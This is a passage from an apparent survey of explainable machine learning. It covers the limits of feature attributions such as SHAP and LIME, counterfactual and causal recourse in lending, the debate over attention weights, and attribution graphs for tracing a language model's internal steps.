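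In almost every experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing. On some tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, such as gradients and LIME, did much better than guessing. On images, every method was close to guessing. The researchers suspect that the networks they trained on tabular data were simpler, so that the slope at one point was a better guide to the model's behaviour nearby.

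The image results give less reason to doubt attributions than the results for tabular data do. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, and few people look at a heat map to learn what would happen if one pixel changed. But lenders use tabular data, and people do ask about single inputs such as income.

Fortunately, an analyst with a definite question can often answer it without an attribution. To find out whether a higher income would lower the applicant's score, the bank can enter $40,000 and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such a check needs. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing an input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. With n random trials she never raises a false alarm, and she detects a sensitive model with probability at least

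1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If δ is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and L is 1, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n runs, or about 92% after five. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

### Whether an explanation rules anything out

An attribution that fails to reveal one thing about a model might still reveal something else. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation gives any information about a model beyond the output itself. Their paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, first circulated in 2025 under the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

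Before the applicant gets an explanation, she knows her own output and perhaps what kind of model the bank uses. Many models fit what she knows. An explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one of them. This is a low bar, so an *informative* explanation has to do more. It has to leave a set of models with a lower *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. The formula is

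Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where x₁ to xₙ are random people and each σᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on a coin toss. For each set of coin tosses, one picks the function in F that matches them best, and the complexity is the average quality of that match. If the models that fit the explanation can match the coin tosses as well as before, the explanation has revealed nothing substantial about how the model treats other people.

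The gradient of a decision tree is non-trivial but not informative. A tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and learning that it is zero rules out only trees that have a step exactly at the applicant's input values. Similarly, if a bank explains a score of 12% by repeating the score, the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model but rules out none of the models the applicant was already considering.

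Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation. One is the *anchor*, which consists of a rule such as "people with an income below $20,000 and a missed payment" and the share of such people who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | linear functions, and functions with limited slopes that change slowly |
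| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
| Some case with a different decision | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| The nearest case with a different decision | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The result is most surprising for SHAP, because its scores take in the whole population through the model's average output. Apart from that average, the scores depend only on the model's outputs for people, real or invented, who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can treat everyone with her exact income differently from everyone who earns a dollar more. The result holds even when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, as long as these can be trees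 of any depth. SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly in such a model, but the contribution of an income of $30,000 implies nothing about the contribution of an income of $30,001.

The developer can restore information by restricting the model, for example by limiting the depth of a tree. An explanation can also restore it by describing a whole region instead of a single point. An anchor without exceptions does this, because everyone it covers gets the same decision. So does the nearest case with a different decision, because everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. In practice, software usually searches for a nearby case, which may not be the nearest. A gradient can also become informative if the bank guarantees that gradients change little within a stated distance of the applicant, but the model's slopes must also be limited.

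Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation of one decision depends on how the model treats other inputs, because every practical method computes the explanation by running the model on them. This answers a possible objection that such an explanation is supposed to describe only that decision, not the rest of the model. Their argument seems right for SHAP, which measures an applicant against a reference population. If the scores are compatible with the model treating those people in almost any way, it is hard to see what the applicant learns from being told that she differs from them.

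The objection about worst cases is stronger against Günther and colleagues than against Bilodeau and colleagues, because Günther and colleagues' paper has no experiments. The set of decision trees of any depth includes trees no bank would use. Günther and colleagues themselves mention that researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose slopes change slowly, so some realistic models may be simple in the relevant sense.

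But the positive results are also weaker than they look, because an explanation counts as informative however little it reveals. For trees of depth K, the proof that SHAP is informative uses samples of at least 2ᴷ people, which is 64 for a depth of 6 and more than a billion for a depth of 30. An informative explanation may therefore reveal almost nothing that anyone could use. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much an explanation reveals to future work.

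Anyone relying on an attribution therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the model is simple enough. Developers can often find one, because they can limit a tree's depth or test how smoothly the output changes, but applicants usually receive only the scores. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods are suitable for audits or high-risk uses of AI unless the explanations come with extra information of this kind. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) return to the gap between what explanations appear to convey and what they provide, and note that interpreting an explanation correctly takes expert knowledge.

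### Methods that disagree

A developer who runs several attribution methods on one prediction often gets different rankings of the inputs. Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors called this the *disagreement problem* in 2022. They found that LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods gave substantially different attributions for the same model, and that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences.

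Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in the same year that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function around the case being explained. The methods differ only in which altered inputs they consider and how they penalise errors, so much of the disagreement between them is to be expected. LIME's own attributions change for the same reason when an analyst changes the kernel width.

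A vote among the methods won't settle which one to believe, because methods that consider similar ranges of inputs tend to agree whether or not those ranges suit the applicant's question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, in *Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating explanations as statistics that summarize a complicated function. The mean and median income of a town can differ without either being wrong, but someone who wants to know what a typical resident earns has to choose the one that answers that question.

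### Models that agree on the decision

The choice of model matters too, because another model might have refused the same applicant and produced a different explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) examined how often this happens by training five kinds of model on 24 datasets, three times each. Four were collections of decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. The study used only the test cases on which all five models predicted the same label, about 68% of the total. It compared how each pair of models ranked the inputs by SHAP score, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

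The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. A correlation of 1 would mean that both models ranked the inputs in the same order. Pairs of tree-based models averaged 0.68, while pairs of a tree-based model and logistic regression averaged 0.42. The differences extended to the most important inputs, with 76.8% of pairs disagreeing about at least one of the top three.

XGBoost and logistic regression made the same predictions on census data about income, but the explanations for XGBoost mostly featured marital status, family relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression featured education, sex and age. A fairness auditor who read only the explanations would worry about sex for one model but not the other. On COMPAS data, which are records of Florida defendants whom a commercial tool scored for their risk of reoffending, the main factor in the explanations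 was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana attributes most of this to the *hypothesis class*, the family of functions that a model belongs to. Linear models can't represent interactions between inputs and trees can, so their SHAP scores differ when interactions matter. A further experiment included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
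|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.51 | 48.8% |

The third row fits the theory poorly, as Thackshanaramana acknowledges. Two neural networks of the same kind disagree nearly as often as models from different families, probably because training them from different random starting points produces different functions.

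There are other reasons for caution about this study, a preprint by a single author. In the test it presents as its central result, two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave perfectly matching rankings. But XGBoost makes few if any random choices at its default settings, so the two models may have been identical. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and this difference in software may account for part of the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement. With LIME, on five of the datasets, that gap was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP.

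Models with "identical predictions" can also differ in their outputs. For example, two models that put an applicant's risk at 51% and 95% both label her a likely defaulter. SHAP scores depend only on a model's outputs, the reference population and the value function. With the same reference population and value function, two models that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same SHAP scores, whatever family they came from. Different scores therefore reflect differences between the models, even if those differences did not affect this applicant's label.

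When equally accurate models give different explanations for the same applicant, each explanation can be correct about its own model. Only one of those models was used to assess her, and she is entitled to that model's explanation. She would be mistaken only if she assumed that anyone predicting her risk would have to give its top-ranked input as the reason. A bank with several equally accurate models could also choose the one whose explanations it prefers.

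One precaution is to calculate how well the rankings from several models agree on a particular case. Thackshanaramana found that when the average correlation among four of the models was above 0.7, there was an 89% chance that the fifth would also agree, compared with 34% when the correlation was below 0.5. These cut-offs come from the same datasets as the results, so they may work less well elsewhere. Even perfect agreement would not show that an explanation is useful, because every model could have learned the same mistake.

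### Sanity checks

Researchers have also looked for tests that a bad method would fail. Julius Adebayo and co-authors published the best-known one in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which examined heat maps meant to show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and computed the heat maps again. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a heat map that hardly changes can't be showing what the trained network learned. Plain gradients passed, but some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, whose maps still traced the outlines of objects.

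The randomisation check is now a standard part of evaluating a new method, but it can only rule methods out. If a bank explained a score of 12% by repeating the score, its explanation would pass, because it would change as soon as someone randomised the model.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder and more practical test than earlier work. They trained models to rely on an irrelevant signal added to the training data, then examined whether explanations would reveal the problem to someone who didn't know what the signal was. They tested feature attributions, rankings of training examples, and measures of the influence of concepts that people can name. They concluded that such explanations may be ineffective for this purpose.

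A developer who suspects that an X-ray model relies on a hospital's watermark can look for the watermark in the heat map, or remove it from the image and run the model again. A developer with no such suspicion has to notice from the heat map that the model is using something it shouldn't, and may miss it.

### When the provider has something to hide

These problems arise even when the provider of an explanation is honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider what happens when the provider may not be. In a *cooperative* setting, the provider and the recipient want the same thing, most clearly when a developer is debugging her own model. In an *adversarial* setting, their interests conflict. For example, a refused applicant may want grounds for a complaint that the bank would rather not supply.

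The same attribution method can be useful for debugging a model but unsuitable for justifying a decision. When LIME attributed the newsgroup classifier's prediction to the word "Posting", a developer could delete the word, run the classifier again and see whether the prediction changed. If the attribution was wrong, the developer would have lost a few minutes. A refused applicant can't run the bank's model, and the bank has no interest in helping her find a mistake.

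The bank also makes most of the choices that determine the scores, including the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference population. For the applicant with a low income and a missed payment, changing only the reference population cut the score for low income from 0.375 to 0.055, and both figures were correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations leave too much room for choice to serve the purposes of laws that require information about automated decisions.

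A dishonest provider can adjust a model so that its explanations look harmless while its decisions about real people stay the same. This works because many attribution methods also depend on the model's outputs for combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. Researchers call this *fairwashing*. An attribution that gives no weight to a sensitive characteristic is therefore poor evidence of fair treatment when it comes from a company that benefits from appearing fair.

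Applicants could try to catch a dishonest provider by pooling their explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor or a group of users who collect many decisions with their explanations and check them for consistency. For example, if a bank tells one person that it refuses everyone with a missed payment, and then approves another person who has missed one, the group has found a contradiction. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove upper and lower bounds on how many decisions the group would need, and the number can be impractically large. Explanations that each cover only a few people are especially hard to check, because two of them seldom apply to the same person.

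An auditor with access to the model is in a much better position because she can test it without relying on the bank's explanations. She can change one entry in a file and run the model again, or compare refusal rates between groups. But somebody has to give her that access, and the bank could still show her a different model from the one it uses.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

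In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should make important decisions with *inherently interpretable* models, which people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the recipient can't tell which ones.

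Rudin calls it largely a myth that complex models predict better than simple ones on tables of meaningful data such as criminal records, though this is the usual defence of complex models. Her main example is a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and number of prior offences, and predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, as often happens, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

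The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average and XGBoost 82.7%, so logistic regression would make 35 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Rudin could reply that the study ran every model at its default settings, and that a carefully designed interpretable model might have closed the gap. But designing such a model takes time and expertise, and a company that sells secret models has little reason to pay for it. Interpretable models are also much harder to build for images and text, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself.

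Other critics question whether simple models are as easy to understand as they seem. Zachary Lipton argued in 2018 that a linear model with very many inputs, or with heavily processed ones, may be no easier to understand than a neural network. Even a small linear model can mislead, as the suppressor variable example showed.

Rudin's proposal solves the problem of trust between the bank and the applicant, provided that the bank publishes the model and uses it to make its decisions. Applying a list of rules does not require choosing a reference population or a kernel width, and a defendant can check what the three rules predict about him. If he is 20 years old and has no prior offences, the list predicts his re-arrest from his age and sex alone.

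## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

A refused applicant who can read the bank's rules can work out what would have got her the loan, but she may not be able to do so from attribution scores. For example, the lenient bank described earlier refuses only people who have both a low income and a missed payment, while the strict bank refuses anyone who has either. Both banks therefore refuse an applicant with both problems. At each bank, half of the applicants have a low income and half have a missed payment, and the two are independent.

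At the lenient bank, each problem gets a Shapley value of 0.375, as before. The strict bank refuses 75% of its applicants, so v(∅) = 0.75. Either problem alone makes refusal certain, so whichever joins first adds 0.25 and the other adds nothing, and each averages 0.125. The two problems therefore have equal scores at each bank, but correcting one, such as a missed payment recorded by mistake, gets her a loan only from the lenient bank. Her scores are lower at the strict bank because refusals are more common there, even though its refusal is harder to reverse.

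### Finding the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. They argue that this can help her understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the bank having to reveal its model. The European Union's Court of Justice has since suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result may be enough of an explanation.

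To find a counterfactual x′ for an applicant x, the software solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The squared term penalises a change that misses the desired output, and d penalises a change that is larger than necessary. The software raises λ, the weight on the squared term, until the output is close enough to y′.

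For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Suppose an applicant could get the loan by earning $5,000 more or by owing $2,000 less, and the MAD is $10,000 for income and $1,000 for debt. The distances are 0.5 and 2, so the software recommends the higher income. But the formula measures how much people differ from one another, and she may find it far easier to pay off $2,000 than to get a raise.

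The explanation depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They asked what changes to each student's inputs would give an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the answers included impossible values for race, such as −0.4, and a grade-point average of 8.4. To get sensible answers, they rescaled the inputs and allowed only the two values for race that occur in the data.

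A counterfactual can combine values that are each possible but can't occur together, such as an age of 20 and 25 years in one job. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore distinguish plausible counterfactuals from feasible ones. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it describes someone who could realistically exist, and *feasible* if the applicant could carry out the change. It is plausible that someone otherwise identical to the applicant has a better credit score, but the applicant can't set her own score directly. She can change it only by doing something else, such as saving more, and she can't change her race at all.

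Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so a bank that gives only one can choose which one the applicant sees. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied selection, partly because the nearest one may involve something the applicant can't change.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The difference between the two banks is easy to describe in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions. At the lenient bank, both problems are necessary for a refusal and neither is sufficient. At the strict bank, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn these ideas into probabilities:

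sufficiency = P(result | factor), necessity = P(factor | result).

| | Lenient bank | Strict bank |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of low income | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Sufficiency of low income for refusal | 0.5 | 1 |
| Necessity of low income for refusal | 1 | 0.67 |
| Decision if she corrects one problem | approved | refused |

The necessity of 1 means that everyone the lenient bank refuses has a low income, so a higher income would certainly get her the loan. At the strict bank, a third of the people refused have high incomes.

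One could instead measure necessity by how often people without the factor fail to get the result. Watson and colleagues compare the two measures with a table of 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a degree. The lender approves 5 of the 50 graduates and 10 of the 50 others. On the alternative measure, a degree appears highly necessary for approval, at 0.8, because the lender refuses 40 of the 50 people without one, even though it refuses 45 of the 50 graduates. On their own measure, the degree's necessity is one third, because only 5 of the 15 people approved have one.

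They also prove that the value function behind Shapley values is itself a probability of sufficiency. The v(income) of 0.5 at the lenient bank is the 0.5 in the table. A Shapley value averages the changes in sufficiency as inputs are added, and the average no longer shows whether the input was necessary.

In these terms, the best advice is the easiest change whose sufficiency for approval exceeds some threshold, such as 95%. That sufficiency has to be calculated from cases like the applicant's. The strict bank approves half of all applicants with high incomes but none who have also missed a payment, so for this applicant, who has missed one, a higher income alone has a sufficiency of zero.

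### Why attributions can't always give advice

A developer might try to design attribution scores that give advice, with a positive score meaning "increase this input" and a negative one "reduce it". In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a person can get a good enough result by changing their inputs by at most some distance δ, it points in a direction that works. They call it *robust* if it is continuous, so that two nearly identical people never get very different scores. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

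Suppose a lender approves loans that run for up to 12 months or for at least 36, and refuses those in between. Applicants can change the length they ask for by up to 15 months. A refused applicant who asked for less than 21 months can succeed only by shortening the loan, so her score must be negative. One who asked for more than 27 can succeed only by lengthening it, so her score must be positive. If the score changes continuously with the length requested, it must be zero somewhere between 21 and 27 months. An applicant whose score is zero gets no advice, although she could have got a loan by asking for either a shorter or a longer one.

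The problem arises even with simple models. Fokkema and colleagues use the function x² in their proof sketch, and they expect the problem with most non-trivial models. Linear models avoid it when the aim is simply to get approved. So does any continuous model whose approved cases form a convex region, meaning that the lender also approves everyone who lies between two people it approves. The lender in the example breaks this condition because it approves 12 and 36 months but refuses 24.

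In Fokkema and colleagues' examples, Integrated Gradients is continuous, so it must sometimes fail to give advice that works. A nearest counterfactual always gives such advice if any exists within reach, but the advice must sometimes change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Someone who asked for a loan of just under 24 months is told to shorten it, while someone who asked for just over 24 is told to lengthen it. Both pieces of advice are correct, although the difference looks arbitrary. Fokkema and colleagues think that advice matters more than continuity here, and they suggest showing people every direction that works.

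The paper includes an example inspired by van Erven's failure to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. The researchers built a model that accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected portrait, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps, so the user could not tell from them that a darker background would have been enough.

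### Acting in the world

A counterfactual describes different entries in an applicant's file that would have changed the decision. *Recourse* is a change she can make in her own life to get a better decision. It may differ from the counterfactual because her actions have side effects.

In an example from Karimi and colleagues, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model adds her salary to five times her balance and requires a total of $225,000. Her total is $200,000. If only one input changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. A raise to $85,000 would then also increase her balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. She would need a raise of $10,000, rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual that changes only her salary.

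Their method, *causal recourse*, looks for the cheapest action whose full consequences change the decision. It calculates the consequences in three steps:

1. It works out what is particular to the applicant. Savings of 30% would give her $22,500, so she has $2,500 from other sources.
2. It sets the input she acts on to its new value, here a salary of $85,000.
3. It recalculates everything that depends on that input. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

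They also tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was being 38, which meant waiting six years. Under causal recourse, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which in their causal model also shortened the loan to 22 months. They count this as 42% less effort, but their measure leaves out any loss to him from borrowing less, and he may have needed the full amount. Across 50 people, counterfactual advice took on average 39% more effort to follow than causal advice when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Causal advice was bound to do at least as well in this comparison, because the method picks the action that takes the least effort according to the same causal model that the researchers used to judge both.

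That causal model is the main weakness. Karimi and colleagues assumed which inputs affect which and used linear regression to estimate how strong the effects are. If the bank's assumptions are wrong, an applicant may get her raise and find that it wasn't enough. One action can also change several inputs directly. A better-paid job raises her income but resets her length of employment, which may count against her.

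Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because such models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They add that people can use counterfactuals to check their files for errors, and the simpler method suits that purpose. If the bank has recorded an applicant's salary wrongly, correcting the entry doesn't change her account balance, so the counterfactual can change the salary alone.

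### Raising the score without becoming a better borrower

The applicant with $25,000 in the bank could also borrow $5,000 from her brother for a week. The lender's model would then approve her, although she is no more able to repay than before. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, separate such actions from real improvement by changing the condition that the advice must satisfy. Causal recourse requires that

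P(model approves | x, do(a)) ≥ t,

where a is the action and t a chosen probability. *Improvement-focused* recourse requires instead that

P(person is in fact qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

The difference matters to applicants as well as lenders, because advice that only raises scores can stop working once many people follow it. Suppose a bank requires a repayment rate of 80%, and it lends to people with $30,000 in savings because 90 out of 100 such borrowers repaid. Another 100 people then reach $30,000 by borrowing from relatives, and only 50 of them repay. The rate falls to 140 out of 200, or 70%. When the bank updates its model, it refuses everyone at that level, including people who saved the money themselves.

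König and colleagues describe a similar case in hiring. A model has learned that good programmers tend to be active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so rejected applicants are advised to be more active there. Software can fake this activity, and if enough people use it, an updated model will stop using GitHub activity as a signal. A master's degree in software engineering is likely to remain a useful signal because people learn something by earning it. They prove that advice stays valid after many people follow it and the model is updated if, once the applicants' new inputs are known, the action they took gives no further information about whether they are qualified. In their experiments, both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse often failed after the model was refitted, while improvement-focused recourse kept working in a wide range of settings.

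### When the model changes before the applicant returns

Banks also update their models for reasons unrelated to advice. An applicant may spend a year raising her income to the recommended $45,000 and find that the new model requires $47,000. *Robust recourse* aims to prevent this by recommending the smallest change that would get her approved under a large enough share of possible future models.

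Suppose five equally accurate models might replace the current one, with cut-offs of $43,000, $45,000, $47,000, $49,000 and $51,000. An income of $45,000 meets two of these cut-offs, so advice to earn that much has a 40% chance of remaining valid. For an 80% chance, the bank has to tell the applicant to earn $49,000. She then has to earn an extra $4,000 to protect herself against the bank's choice of model.

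Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that the bank should share this burden. If it picks one of the two models that accept $45,000, it can honour its earlier advice without losing accuracy. They simulated this process in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. In each run, they trained a model on half of the data, advised the people it rejected, then trained 100 candidate replacements on the other half and kept those that were about equally good. They found that robust advice pushes people towards the parts of the data where favourable outcomes are most common. These parts tend to reflect how the majority behaves, so the advice is hardest on underrepresented groups. Their remedy works only if at least one good new model accepts people who followed the old advice, and after a recession there may be none.

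A direct comparison of robust methods comes from Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*. They generated advice for a neural network trained on German credit data, then tested it on a network trained on a different version of the data. The figures seem to be shares of all the recommendations, including those that failed at the start:

| Method | Worked on the original network | Worked on the later network |
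|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% |

All seven methods are meant to produce recommendations that stay valid, but for six of them at least 24% failed on the later network. LARR's perfect score is less impressive because the method found no valid recommendations for a neural network on the COMPAS data. Robust recommendations can also be very demanding. On COMPAS, ROAR's recommendations required changing all seven inputs, compared with one for the method of Wachter and colleagues.

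These tests edit entries in a data file and run the new model on them. The results therefore hold only if people carry out the advice exactly, and the tests don't measure how many people could.

### Good advice from a bad rule

After Wachter and colleagues corrected the distance measure in their law-school example, the software's explanation for one black student was that the prediction would have been average "if your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". This is true of the network. The student can't change race, but the explanation is still useful because it shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that this may be evidence of discrimination, though it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. They also warn against concluding that race was irrelevant to white students' predictions just because the software never suggested that those students change their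 race.

Suppose a law school used these predictions to choose its students, and the developers marked race as an input that nobody can change, which is a sensible constraint for software that gives advice. The explanation would then give a rejected black applicant a higher LSAT score as a target, without mentioning race. The advice would be true, and an applicant who followed it might well get in. But the school would still be demanding a higher score from black applicants than from white applicants with the same grades.

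## Explaining the output of a language model

A language model returns a text rather than a single number, as a credit model does, so an analyst first has to choose which part of the text to explain. Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token with a high score and adds it to the text. Most attribution methods explain the logit of one token.

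Suppose a bank gives a language model an applicant's letter and tells it to answer "approve" or "refuse". The model answers "refuse", and the bank wants to know which words in the letter led to that answer.

### Scores for the words of a prompt

The simplest method removes one word or phrase at a time. Madsen and colleagues write the score of item i as

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i),

where x is the prompt and ℓ is the logit of the answer. Suppose the letter includes both "I lost my job" and "I am unemployed", and the logit for "refuse" is 3. If the bank deletes either phrase, the logit only falls to 2.9, because the other phrase conveys the same fact. If it deletes both, the logit falls to 1. Each phrase scores 0.1, although together they added 2. Shapley values would give each phrase 1, but they take too long to compute exactly for a whole letter.

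Removing words also produces texts that nobody would write. "I have not missed a payment" means the opposite without "not" and is barely English without "missed". Madsen and colleagues point out that a model's response to gaps that were absent from its training data may mean little, as with the impossible combinations of inputs in a loan file.

Gradient methods don't require deleting words. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so software can compute the gradient of the logit with respect to those numbers. But a gradient describes only the effect of slight changes to the embedding, and replacing "unemployed" with any other English word changes it by more than that. Integrated Gradients accounts for the whole change from a baseline to the actual embedding, but the baseline has to be an embedding that represents the absence of a word, and most language models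 have never learned one.

### The dispute over attention

Many researchers hoped to read the importance of words directly from the model's attention weights. An *attention* mechanism combines information from different positions in a text by taking a weighted average, Σ αᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the network's internal state at word i and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. The model already computes these weights for every prediction, so they require no extra computation, and they make an attractive heat map.

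In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should produce a different prediction. But they often found a completely different set of weights that left the output effectively unchanged. Even shuffling the weights at random often made little difference.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. The networks tested mostly process the whole sentence before applying attention, so the state at each word already contains information about its neighbours. If the states at "never" and "late" each contribute 0.8 before weighting, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 0.8, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9, although the first heat map highlights "never" and the second highlights "late". Simpler networks that process each word separately did better on these tests.

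Other evidence was mixed. According to a survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found that the words with the most attention usually influenced the output more than those with the least, but that many words had to be removed before the decision changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded to the critics with their own tests. On some datasets, a model that weighted every word equally did about as well as the original, so attention could explain little there. But a simpler network given the learned weights did much better than the same network trained without them, which showed that the weights contained information about which words mattered.

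The two sides were partly answering different questions. Attention weights can be informative about a prediction even if other weights would have produced the same prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate never settled whether attention is an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention as an explanation when methods designed to score inputs already exist. It also notes that most of the debate concerned small classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have many.

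A heat map can look right to people but fail to show which words most influenced the model's prediction. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) describes a model whose attention people judged sensible 93.3% of the time. Yet checking words in order of attention would have taken about 17 tries, on average, to find the most influential one, more than checking them in random order.

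### Long answers and hidden steps

If the bank's model writes a 300-word reply to a 200-word letter, a full attribution contains 60,000 scores, one for each pair of words. Adding up the scores for each word of the letter combines its influence on the decision to refuse with its influence on grammar and politeness. The model's own earlier words also affect the rest of the reply. Once it has written "Unfortunately", much of what follows depends on that word, and an attribution for a later word may give a high score to "Unfortunately" instead of to anything the applicant wrote.

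Scores for prompt words also leave out any step between the prompt and the answer. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". "Dallas" and "capital" would probably score highly. But the scores can't show whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the answer, because "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

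### Tracing the steps inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains a language model's output with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how parts of the model affect one another as it produces one token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build one.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and layers of artificial neurons, which process it at each position. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the neurons' combined output from *features*, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They use 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training minimises the squared error of the reproduction plus a penalty for using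 many features at once.

Replacing the neurons with the features gives a *replacement model*, which is only a rough copy of the original. The largest replacement model built for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of moderately difficult prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add *error nodes*, which supply what the features fail to reproduce, and hold the attention weights fixed at their original values. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

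The graph shows the effect of each feature s on each later feature t as

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the effect is 1.5. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input, as the scores in a complete attribution add up to the output. Finally, the researchers remove the weakest parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.

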